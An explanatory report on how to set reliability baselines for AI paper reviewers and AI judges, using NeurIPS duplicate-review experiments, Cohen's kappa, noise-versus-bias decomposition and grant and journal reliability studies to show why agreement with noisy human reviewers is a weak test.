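# Setting reliability baselines for AI evaluators when human judgment is noisy

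## Why agreement with human reviewers is a weak test

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects work. Some evaluators referee scientific papers, and others oversee AI systems by grading their output. Developers usually test an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, and they publish the result as a rate of agreement or a correlation. There is no answer key for the quality of a research paper, so they use expert opinion as the nearest substitute. But experts often disagree with one another, and some of the opinions they share are wrong.

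An AI referee that agrees with human decisions on 80% of papers may do little better on that measure than a program that rejects every paper unread. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS gave each of 882 papers to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of them, so they agreed on 77%. The committees accepted only about 23% of the papers, so a program that rejected all of them would also have agreed with the committees about 77% of the time. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public scores that disagreement was similar in other years at ICLR, a comparable conference, where two committees would have split on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025.

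### How a conference reviews a paper

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook describes how the conference reviews papers. Authors submit their papers anonymously. Reviewers, who are researchers in the field, bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers match papers to reviewers. Each reviewer writes an assessment, scores the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives it an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. After the authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper with the area chair, who manages its review, and may revise their assessments. The area chair recommends acceptance or rejection and discusses the decision with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs. The reviewers, area chair and senior area chair make up the paper's committee.

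The handbook tells area chairs not to focus too much on scores, and NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) acknowledges that how chairs weigh the reviews largely determines which papers get in. "Agreement with humans" can therefore refer to agreement with a reviewer's score or with a committee's decision, and an AI may do well on one and badly on the other. Timing also matters, because reviewers who have read each other's comments are no longer independent. Huang points out that the public ICLR scores date from after the discussion, so some of the agreement in them comes from reviewers moving towards one another.

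This kind of review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. In single-blind review, the reviewers see the authors' names. Double-blind anonymity is incomplete. Under NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), reviewers and area chairs could not see the authors' identities, but senior area chairs and programme chairs could. Authors may also post a copy with their names on it online while the paper is under review, and the conference can only ask reviewers not to look for it.

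An AI evaluator usually takes the reviewer's place in this process. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) uses a typical set-up, in which software turns the paper into plain text, with captions standing in for the figures, and a prompted model returns a written review with an overall score. Conferences have so far not let such a score stand alone. The AI conference AAAI-26 added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). In an experiment at NeurIPS (2026), the model only assists reviewers. The organisers randomly assign reviewers to work with or without it on each paper, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which is which.

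*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that AAAI participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones on technical accuracy and other criteria, though they also complained that the AI misread equations and had trouble telling large problems from small ones. Hatzel and colleagues object that popularity does not show that an AI reaches the same judgments as a human reviewer. For that reason, researchers who treat human reviews as the gold standard also measure agreement. But human reviews are a poor standard because reviewers agree only weakly with each other. On the 984 computational linguistics papers that Hatzel and colleagues studied, the overall scores that different humans gave the same paper had a correlation of only 0.264, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

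*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether a model could replace an expert in judging individual review comments, using 908 comments that two humans had already annotated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the humans 87.9%, 56.7% and 85.6% of the time on three criteria, and the humans agreed with each other 85.8%, 59.9% and 88.0% of the time. The model's agreement was close to human level on all three, but the humans often disagreed on the second criterion, so nearly matching them there is weak evidence that the model judges reliably.

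### Noise, bias and the error equation

To say what is wrong with a reference (the human ratings or decisions with which a tester compares an evaluator), one has to separate noise from bias. In judgment, noise is unwanted scatter in verdicts on the same item, and bias is error in a consistent direction. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate the difference with teams of friends at a shooting range. A noisy team's shots scatter around the bull's-eye, while a biased team's shots land close together but off to one side, so anyone can predict where its next shot will go.

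Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same item agree. Validity is how well a judgment measures what it should. A team whose shots land close together but to one side of the target has high reliability and poor validity.

Variation in judgment is noise only when it is unwanted. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical, and that variation becomes noise when an organisation means to decide with one voice. Peer review falls between these cases. A theorist and an experimentalist will notice different things in a paper, and a conference has good reason to want both sets of comments. But if acceptance depends on which of them happened to read the paper, its author can reasonably call the difference noise.

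The two kinds of error add up in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. The equation follows from writing each error as the bias plus a deviation from it, then squaring and averaging. The cross term drops out because the deviations average zero.

A paper might deserve a 5 on the six-point scale but have four reviewers, all from a field whose members look down on its topic.

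| Reviewer | Score | Error | Squared error | Deviation from the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | 9 | −2 |
| B | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 6 | +1 | 1 | +2 |
| Average | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The average error is −1, so bias² is 1. The squared deviations average 2, which is noise². They add up to the 3 in the fourth column. When the area chair averages the scores, A's harshness and D's generosity cancel, and the result is 4. This is still one point too low because averaging does not remove the reviewers' shared bias.

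The cancellation is exact only because of the numbers chosen. A panel of *n* independent reviewers with this bias and this noise has an expected squared error of 1 + 2/*n*. That is 3 for one reviewer, 1.5 for four and about 1.1 for sixteen, and it stays above 1 however large the panel is.

An AI evaluator that gives the same paper 3.5 every time has no noise but a bias of −1.5, so its squared error is 2.25. Averaging repeated runs doesn't reduce that error, because every run gives the same score. The error is smaller than a single human reviewer's on average but larger than a four-person panel's, so whether the AI is "better than humans" depends on how many reviewers it is compared with.

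The table also shows why noise is easier to measure than bias. Filling in the two error columns requires knowing that the paper deserves a 5, but filling in the last column doesn't. Kahneman therefore recommends that organisations run a "noise audit", in which they give the same realistic case to many people who do the same job and look at the spread of their answers. At one insurance company, the executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the audit found a difference of roughly 55%. Such an audit cannot detect the shared prejudice in the example above, because a prejudice that everyone holds produces no spread.

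### Severity, taste and occasion

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three parts. Level noise is the difference in how harsh judges are overall. Pattern noise comes from differences in taste. If one judge rewards novelty and another rewards careful experiments, they rank the same papers differently even when their average scores match. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's decisions from one time to another. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

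Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, estimated how much severity and taste affect ratings. They analysed 239,521 ratings by 12,649 experts on H1 Connect, a platform where specialists recommend published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. In their simplest model, differences in severity between experts accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings, and differences between papers accounted for 18%. In a model that also let each expert weight features such as novelty or technical advance differently, severity and these personal weightings together accounted for 61% of the variance, most of it from the weightings. Papers and journals together accounted for 7%.

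The 7% would be a poor guide to conference submissions. Every paper on the platform had already passed peer review and interested an expert, so the papers varied less in quality than submissions would. The experts also tagged the features themselves, so some of the apparent difference in taste may reflect how they tag. Still, taste outweighed severity by about four to one in the full model. An organiser can correct for a harsh reviewer by raising all of that reviewer's scores by the same amount, but this can't correct for differences in taste, because reviewers with different tastes rank the papers differently.

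The division matters even more for an AI evaluator. One reviewer's dislike of theoretical papers is noise for the conference, since the next reviewer may love them. If one model with the same dislike reads every submission, the dislike becomes a bias against all theoretical papers, and it can do more damage even if the model is no more opinionated than the average human reviewer.

### What 80% agreement can hide

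An AI referee can have the same agreement rate with a committee whether it is more accurate than the committee or less. Suppose every paper has a right decision and a committee reaches it on 87 of 100 papers. Two such committees with independent errors would agree on about 77 papers, which is the NeurIPS figure. Now suppose an AI referee agrees with one of these committees on 80 papers. At best, the 20 disagreements include all 13 of the committee's mistakes, and the AI is right on 93 papers. At worst, the AI repeats all 13 mistakes and adds 20 of its own, so it is right on only 67.

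A good evaluator can therefore score badly on agreement. A flawless one would agree with this committee on only 87 papers, and an AI that agreed on 95 would have to repeat at least eight of the committee's mistakes. The same problem affects written comments. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) argues that human reviews are unfit as a gold reference because reviewers often mention only the most salient points and sometimes get them wrong. An AI that finds a real flaw the humans missed is then marked down for it. The problem grows as the models improve. King and Worthington found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had rated the experts' reviews unusually highly. If they are right, a test of agreement now penalises some AI reviewers for being better than the people they are compared with.

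A biased evaluator can score well if the human reviewers it is compared with share its bias. NeurIPS warns its area chairs that unfashionable subjects often do not get fair treatment. A model that has learned from past reviews to mark such subjects down will agree more often with the next batch of human reviewers, and a developer who removed the habit would see the agreement rate fall. The same goes for any favouritism towards famous authors that a model learns from human data. This seems the most dangerous of the errors, because the usual remedy for a noisy reference, averaging more human reviewers, makes it worse. Averaging removes the noise but keeps the bias the reviewers share, so a model with the same bias matches the reference more closely.

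An evaluator can also give the same answer every time and be wrong. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), a study of AI judges that grade AI answers, notes that a judge may consistently prefer a certain style of response even when that style has nothing to do with quality. Consistency is also very easy to achieve. Hatzel and colleagues included a dummy reviewer that gave every paper 2.5 out of 5, roughly the human average. Its scores differed from the mean human score by 0.68 points on average, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with the prompt that gave it the best correlation with humans, was off by 0.69. The dummy was perfectly repeatable and close to the human scores, but it could not tell a good paper from a bad one.

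Anyone testing an AI evaluator should first measure how often independent people disagree about the same items. Corrected for chance agreement, this gives a standard, and the tester can then compare the AI and individual humans against the same reference. The next step is to measure how consistently the AI agrees with itself across runs and prompts. Bias needs separate tests, first for favouritism towards prestigious authors, in both humans and the AI, and then for mistakes that several AI evaluators share or that humans do not make. All these tests depend partly on opinion, so the tester also needs cases with a known answer, such as papers with errors planted on purpose. The pass mark depends on the use, since some mistakes that are acceptable in a tool that suggests comments to authors are unacceptable in one that rejects papers. The tester should decide the pass mark last, but must do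 so before seeing the AI's results.

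## Measuring how much human reviewers disagree

The most direct way to measure disagreement is to have two committees review the same papers without knowing about each other, then count how often their decisions differ. Conferences rarely do this because it doubles the reviewing work for every paper in the sample. NeurIPS has done it twice, in 2014 and 2021. Huang describes these experiments as the only direct measurements of how often a new set of reviewers would change a conference's decision.

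### Running a duplicate-review experiment

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers randomly into two groups. They divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups covered the necessary expertise. Each paper went to one committee from each group, and its authors replied to each committee separately. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166. Before the results came in, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers and Lawrence guessed 20%. The median forecast on a public prediction site was about 30%. The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%.

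Beygelzimer and colleagues, the programme chairs in 2021, repeated the experiment on a larger scale with tighter controls. They again chose 10% of submissions at random, so the result applies to the whole conference and not only to difficult papers. They assigned each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then copied the paper and split these people at random between the two copies. The two area chairs reported to different senior area chairs. If the organisers later invited another reviewer for one copy, the software barred that person from reviewing the other.

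The committees did not know about the experiment. The organisers gave the copies old identification numbers from withdrawn abstracts, since a run of new numbers could have revealed them. Concealment was weaker in 2014, when the area chairs, unlike the reviewers, knew which papers were duplicates. Cortes and Lawrence concede that the chairs may have treated those papers slightly better.

The organisers had to tell authors about the experiment because each would receive two sets of reviews. In 2021 they did so just before the reviews came out, and asked authors to keep the experiment secret and respond to each set independently. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. This rule protected authors from being disadvantaged by the experiment, and it let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. The experiment also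 added about 10% to the conference's reviewing workload.

Some authors did not answer both sets of reviews with equal care. A few told the organisers that they would reply in detail only for the copy with the higher scores, and for 50 papers, authors commented on that copy alone. Only two of those 50 papers were accepted, so completely ignoring one set of reviews can explain very few of the disagreements. Partial neglect is harder to rule out. The committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the papers outside the experiment, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that the authors' behaviour explains the difference.

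A tester can check for this problem by comparing the committees' scores before the authors reply. In 2021 the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 at that stage and 0.586 at the end, so the replies and discussions hardly brought the committees closer. Members of the same committee did move closer in a study of ICLR that Huang cites, where disagreement among a paper's reviewers fell by 9–10% after the authors replied. A tester therefore needs two separate committees, not just several reviewers who have talked to one another.

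### Calculating the chance baseline and kappa

The 2021 experiment ended with 882 papers that were still under review when the first reviews came out.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The disagreement rate is the share of papers that only one committee accepted. That is 107 + 96 = 203 papers out of 882, or 23.0%.

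Whether a 23.0% disagreement rate is high depends on how often the committees would disagree by chance. If each committee accepted papers at random but at its actual rate (23.4% for the first and 22.1% for the second), the first would accept a paper that the second rejected 0.234 × 0.779 = 18.2% of the time. The reverse would happen 0.221 × 0.766 = 16.9% of the time, so the chance baseline is 35.1%.

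Cohen's kappa puts the two figures on one scale, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ chance disagreement) = 1 − 23.0/35.1 ≈ 0.345

The committees therefore avoided roughly 35% of the disagreements that random decisions would have produced. The program that rejects every paper unread has a kappa of 0 despite its 77% agreement, because random decisions would produce just as many disagreements.

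Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one of the two answers is rare. Reviewers in the experiment could also flag papers for an ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The two sets agreed on 95.6% of the 882 papers, but kappa was only about 0.11.

Authors may care more about how an accepted paper would fare with the other committee. The two committees made 401 acceptances (206 + 195), and in 203 of these cases, or 50.6%, the other committee did not accept the paper. Random decisions would have produced 77.3%. A rejected paper had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other committee. The 50.6% and 14.9% figures describe the same 203 disagreements, so anyone who quotes one should say what it is a percentage of. Huang warns that 50.6% also appears in the 2014 results with the opposite meaning, as the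 share of acceptances that the other committee *upheld* (44 out of 87).

For 2014, the same calculation uses 22 papers that both committees accepted, 43 that only one accepted and 101 that both rejected. It gives a chance baseline of 38.7% and a kappa of 0.33. Beygelzimer and colleagues report a 31% improvement over chance for that year because they rounded the acceptance rate to 25%.

Neither experiment is very precise. Huang gives a 95% confidence interval of 19.2–32.6% for the disagreement rate in 2014 and 20.2–25.8% for 2021. With the acceptance rates fixed, the 2021 interval corresponds to a kappa between about 0.27 and 0.43. Figures for accepted papers are less certain, since each committee in 2014 accepted fewer than 45. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would uphold between 38% and 64% of acceptances. NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions in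 2021 as in 2014, and many researchers believed that its reviewing had become more random. The two experiments show no such increase, though they could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points.

### What to do with withdrawn papers

Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the reviews. They withdrew both copies, so these papers are among the 580 that neither committee accepted. The calculation counts them as agreements even though neither committee decided on them.

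Without them, the disagreement rate is 203 out of 764, or 26.6%. The acceptance rates rise to 27.0% and 25.5%, the chance baseline rises to 38.7%, and kappa falls to about 0.31. The 50.6% figure doesn't change, because it concerns only accepted papers.

The 23.0% disagreement rate is right if both committees would have rejected all 118 withdrawn papers, and 26.6% is right if they would have split on these as often as on the rest. Authors tend to withdraw after bad reviews, so the true rate is probably between the two. For a tester, it matters most that the human and AI figures cover the same papers. If the AI evaluator is judged only on papers that reached a decision, the comparable human figure is 26.6%. Using 23.0% would make the humans look more consistent than they were on those papers.

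### Why stricter selection is more arbitrary

NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few for spotlights or oral presentations. In 2021, area chairs also marked decisions they would be willing to move up or down a level. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to work out what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement rate | Chance baseline | Kappa | Acceptances the other committee would not share |
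|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 0.08 | 89% |
| All except the weakest posters | 16.0% | 20.3% | 26.9% | 0.25 | 63% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35.1% | 0.35 | 51% |
| Actual decisions plus the strongest rejects | 34.4% | 29.4% | 45.1% | 0.35 | 43% |

The published disagreement rate for the first row is 5.8%, but the counts in the paper give 48 out of 882, or 5.4%.

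Stricter selection lowers the disagreement rate, since two committees that reject nearly every paper will mostly agree. But it also lowers the share of accepted papers that both committees chose. One committee picked 29 papers for orals and spotlights, the other picked 25, and only three were on both lists.

A paper can clear a high bar because it is outstanding or because it is good and drew generous reviewers. There are far more good papers than outstanding ones, so as the bar rises, lucky papers make up a larger share of those that clear it. Their luck doesn't carry over to a second committee, so most of them fall short there. The choice of orals and spotlights also depends on matters such as whether a paper will interest a broad audience, and people may disagree about these more than about technical quality.

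Accepting more papers did not raise agreement: kappa stayed at 0.35 when the acceptance rate rose from 22.7% to 34.4%. A human baseline for an AI evaluator therefore applies only near the acceptance rate at which it was measured. A kappa of 0.25 would be poor for a model making ordinary accept-or-reject decisions but three times the human figure for a model choosing spotlights.

### What the area chairs thought

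After the 2021 decisions came out, the organisers contacted the area chairs and senior area chairs of the 203 papers on which the committees had disagreed. They showed each chair the other committee's reviews and discussion and asked for the chair's view of the difference. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right.

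The organisers received answers about only 99 of the 203 papers, and heard from both sides on just 18. People who answered the survey may also have been more careful reviewers than those who did not. Still, the chairs' marks support the idea that many papers were borderline. The disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if a split counts as agreement whenever a chair had marked the decision as one that could change to match the other committee's. This 16.0% is not comparable with the 35.1% chance baseline, because a looser definition of agreement also makes chance agreement more likely.

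The two committees reached opposite decisions even on 24 papers where the members of each committee were unanimous. So a test set of "clear" cases, built by keeping only the papers on which all three or four reviewers agreed, may still include papers that another group would decide differently.

### How much of a score is opinion

Cortes and Lawrence also tried to find out how much of a reviewer's score reflects the paper. They treated each score from 2014 as a sum of three parts:

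score = quality of the paper + severity of the reviewer + this reviewer's particular opinion of this paper

Most reviewers scored several papers and most papers had several reviewers, so a statistical model could separate the effects of a paper's quality, a reviewer's severity and a reviewer's particular opinion of a paper. From about 6,000 scores, Cortes and Lawrence estimated variances of 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for severity and 1.27 for particular opinion. Leaving severity aside, opinion accounts for about half of the remaining variation.

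"Quality" here means whatever the reviewers of a paper have in common, so it includes any bias they share. "Opinion" covers everything else, including considered objections and careless readings, which the model cannot separate.

The figure of one half is probably too low. If opinion is half of each score, two individual reviewers should have a correlation of 0.50. Averages over several reviewers should match more closely, because some of the individual opinions cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the averages of two groups of *k* reviewers, where *r* is the correlation between two single reviewers:

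correlation of averages = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With three reviewers and *r* = 0.50, the predicted correlation between the two committees' average scores is 0.75. The actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence's model predicts 0.50 for single reviewers, although they treat the 0.55 for committee averages as a match. Working backwards from 0.55 gives a single-reviewer correlation of about 0.29, which would mean that about 70% of a corrected score is opinion. Huang's calculation for 2021 gives similar single-reviewer correlations, 0.26 if committees had four reviewers and 0.32 if they had three.

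One likely reason for the gap is that reviewers of the same paper influence one another. In a model fitted to only one committee per paper, the resulting agreement looks like shared recognition of quality. Huang's estimates for ICLR have the same problem. Huang used the public scores to estimate how noisy the reviewers are, then simulated two committees for each paper. When tested against NeurIPS 2021 with four reviewers per committee, this method predicted 21.9% disagreement, while the experiment had found 26.6%. The prediction rose to 25.7% when Huang also let the simulated area chairs' decisions vary at random.

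The method is still useful to a tester who cannot collect duplicate reviews, but it probably overstates how reliable humans are. It also gives an idea of how much extra reviewers would help. In the simulations, going from two reviewers to four lowered disagreement by only 5 to 8 percentage points.

### Journals and grants

Journal reviewers also agree only weakly. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17. Many of the studies used a different measure, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the manuscripts. It averaged 0.34, so about two thirds of the variation came from something else.

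Even these averages may be too high. Larger studies found lower agreement, which Bornmann and colleagues read as a sign that small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. An analysis that gave more weight to the large studies put the intraclass correlation at only 0.23. The kappa of 0.17 compares individual reviewers, while the NeurIPS figure compares the decisions of whole committees, so the two figures do not show that journals are half as reliable as NeurIPS.

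*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on grants, with 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. After exclusions, the intraclass correlation was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average score of a whole group, typically three to five reviewers. To reach 0.75, which researchers commonly call "good", the funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. Earlier studies found similar results. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, and Hesselberg and colleagues quote a single-reviewer figure of 0.26 for that study. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites other single-reviewer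 figures between 0.19 and 0.23.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework*, however, reports very high agreement among reviewers of European research fellowships and grants, even before they discussed the proposals, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason.

Two of the Norwegian funders show why such comparisons are difficult. Reviewers for the Kavli Trust differed from the average score for an application by 1.00 point on a seven-point scale, and reviewers for the Foundation Dam by only 0.54. Yet the intraclass correlation was higher at Kavli (0.26) than at Dam (0.18). Dam reviewers gave similar scores to nearly every application, while scores at Kavli were much more spread out, which made it easier to tell strong applications from weak ones despite the larger disagreements.

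An intraclass correlation depends on both the judges and the items they judge. An AI evaluator will look more reliable when tested on a mixture of excellent and very poor papers than on a conference's borderline cases, and so will human reviewers. To compare the AI with humans fairly, a tester has to give both the same papers.

### The same score in different fields

Reviewers in different fields may also use the same scale differently. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into topics and compared acceptance rates for papers with the same average score. Among papers with an average score of about 5, ICLR accepted 52.6% in the five most favoured topics and 6.6% in the five least favoured.

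This eightfold difference is an extreme case. The topics in those groups had only about 80 papers each at that score, so chance must account for some of the spread, and the figures pool six years of changing standards. In 2026 alone, the typical gap between two topics at the same score was about 6 percentage points. Still, Xu and colleagues found that a paper's topic helped predict its acceptance even after accounting for score and year, though they cannot say why. Area chairs might be correcting for harsh reviewers in some fields, using information that the scores leave out, or applying different standards for no good reason.

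Whatever the cause, a tester who pools all fields may misread an AI evaluator's results. Suppose reviewers in one field score harshly and the area chairs there correct for it. An AI that applies one scale to every field would then disagree with those reviewers' scores but match the chairs' decisions. Reporting agreement separately for each field would reveal this, though each field's human baseline would be less certain because it would rest on fewer papers.

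### Error or difference of view

Some disagreement is useful, as when a theorist and an experimentalist notice different things in a paper. Bornmann and colleagues quote researchers who think too much agreement is a bad sign, because it may mean an editor has picked reviewers who think alike. The Norwegian data partly fit this view. Outside experts disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more.

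Consistent decisions can still be wrong. Reviewers will make mistakes in any case, and Cortes and Lawrence would prefer that they make different ones, so that no kind of paper is always at a disadvantage. Among the papers accepted in 2014, they found no relation between review scores and later citations.

Hesselberg and colleagues answer the defence of disagreement with the example of a thermometer. It is still useful if two readings taken moments apart differ by 0.3 °C, but nobody can rely on it if they differ by 3 °C, however good the reason for the difference. This seems right when a decision depends on the score, because with so few reviewers per paper, the balance of views is partly luck.

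The area chairs' comments from 2021 show several kinds of disagreement. Some papers were borderline, some divided experts over the value of the work, and some had a serious problem that only one committee found, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier research. Missing an error in a proof is a mistake by any standard. Beygelzimer and colleagues do not say how many of the 203 disagreements came from missed problems, so the best experiment available cannot show how much human disagreement is error.

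Researchers running a new experiment could find out why committees disagree by having a third group of experts read both sets of reviews for each disputed paper and classify the dispute. The answer would affect what testers can expect of an AI evaluator. When two committees differ about a paper's value, the AI cannot agree with both and should not be faulted for siding with one. When they differ because one committee missed a broken proof, testers can reasonably expect the AI to notice it.

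### AI-written reviews in the human baseline

A human baseline built from recent reviews may include some written by AI. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detection program on all the reviews for ICLR 2026. It classed 15,899 as fully AI-generated and found some sign of AI use in more than half. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* gives the total as 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers, or nearly four per paper. ICLR let reviewers use AI to correct spelling and grammar, but treated a review written wholly by AI as a possible breach of its code of ethics.

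Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector, so the estimate needs outside support. The best evidence for it is a control test on reviews from ICLR 2022, which were written before the release of ChatGPT. The program classed none of them as fully AI-generated, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the 21%, unless people's own writing has since come to resemble that of AI. The control test does not measure how many AI-written reviews the program misses. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) looked at 58 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-generated, and Pangram's program classed 86.2% of these as fully AI-generated. This is somewhat reassuring, though the accusations do not prove that AI wrote the reviews.

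If AI-written reviews were spread evenly, about 60% of papers with four reviews would have at least one. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that these reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for human reviews, and stressed different strengths and weaknesses. Their scores also predicted the final decisions less well. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared 8,015 papers that had at least one review of each kind. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted one had the higher average score 82% of the time with human reviews and 71% of the time with AI-written ones. This gap doesn't prove that the AI judged the papers less well, because area chairs read the reviews before deciding and may have discounted those that looked machine-made.

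Reviewers' use of AI could make a human baseline too high or too low. Two reviewers who paste a paper into the same model may give it similar scores, which would make humans look more reliable than they are. If one review is AI-written and generous while the other is human-written and strict, humans would look less reliable. The comparison with an AI evaluator is at greater risk, because the evaluator may get credit for agreeing with people when it is agreeing with a similar model.

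The NeurIPS experiments took place before ChatGPT, so their baselines do not have this problem. But NeurIPS has published both sets of reviews for every accepted paper in the 2021 experiment, and newer models may have been trained on them. A tester who needs a fresh baseline would do better to recruit reviewers who agree to work without AI, and still check their reviews with an AI-text detector.

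## Turning human disagreement into a standard

Testers who know how much reviewers disagree still have to decide what to require of an AI evaluator. Two NeurIPS committees agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.35. A tester might require an AI to reach at least that level, or might conclude that committees are too unreliable to set a standard. The tester has to choose which humans, if any, the AI must match, and then compare it with them on equal terms.

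### Four possible standards

The natural standard to start with is the average single reviewer, since an AI referee usually replaces one reviewer. The data are also easy to get, because any batch of papers with three reviews each will do. But this standard is low. Conferences can tolerate weak reviewers because each one reads only a few papers and has colleagues who may catch the mistakes, while a model that reads every submission repeats its weaknesses on all of them. Matching the average reviewer may justify using an AI as one of several reviewers, but not letting it decide alone.

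A tester could set a stricter standard by requiring the AI to match the best-qualified reviewer. Someone who submits a difficult proof wants a reader who works on such proofs, and an AI that equals the average reviewer may miss what a specialist would notice. But it is hard to know who the best reviewer is. Choosing whoever agrees most with colleagues rewards conformity and, over a handful of papers, luck. Appointing an expert in advance is safer. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes using that expert's judgments as the reference and testing whether the AI or an ordinary annotator (a person who labels data by hand) comes closer to them. The expert's personal taste then becomes part of the reference. The result also depends on how good the ordinary annotators are, and Calderon and colleagues concede that their method cannot fully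 prevent a tester from recruiting weak ones to make the model look better.

The whole panel is the right comparison when the AI would make the decision, because conferences act on committees' decisions, not on single reviews. A panel is also less noisy than one person, but it keeps any bias that its members share, and a tester can measure its reliability directly only by convening a second panel, as NeurIPS did. A panel is too high a standard for an AI that writes just one of the reviews.

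The last option is a fixed criterion, such as whether the evaluator finds an error planted in the paper. It does not depend on human opinion, so noise in human judgment does not affect it, and an AI can do better on it than people do. But it covers only the parts of a reviewer's job that have a known answer, which excludes judging originality.

A cutoff such as "a correlation of at least 0.75 with reviewers" depends on human opinion, even if it looks like a fixed criterion. Calderon and colleagues note that researchers have no established threshold for when a model agrees with people well enough to replace them. On noisy data, even a perfect evaluator may fall short of the threshold a tester picks.

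The choice should therefore depend on whether the AI would replace a reviewer or a committee. In both cases, a fixed criterion is worth adding wherever one exists, because it can expose errors the humans share.

### Scoring a held-out reviewer

To compare an AI with the average reviewer, the tester sets aside one human review of each paper and averages the scores from the others. The tester then scores both the held-out reviewer and the AI against that average. Neither has an easier test, because both judge the same papers and are scored against the same average.

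In *Style over Substance*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this with 504 papers from ICLR 2026. They rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1 and measured alignment as 1 minus the gap between a score and the reference. The held-out humans averaged 0.835. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher (0.882), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) scored lower.

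Measuring how well the AI matches the average of all the reviewers, but how well each human matches just one other reviewer, favours the AI. An average of three reviewers' scores contains less noise than one reviewer's score, so anyone who can judge papers at all will match the average more closely than they match a single score.

The opposite mistake is to score a human against an average that includes the human's own score. This favours the human because their score is partly being compared with itself.

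### Calculating the noise ceiling

Even a perfect evaluator cannot match noisy human judgments exactly. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation such an evaluator could reach with those judgments, and a tester can calculate it from how much the humans disagree.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) provides suitable data from the ICLR 2027 conference. Guo collected the public scores on 6 November 2026, one day after the conference released the first reviews. Reviewers rated papers from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Across the 36,464 active submissions with three reviews, one reviewer's rating correlated only 0.20 with the mean of the other two.

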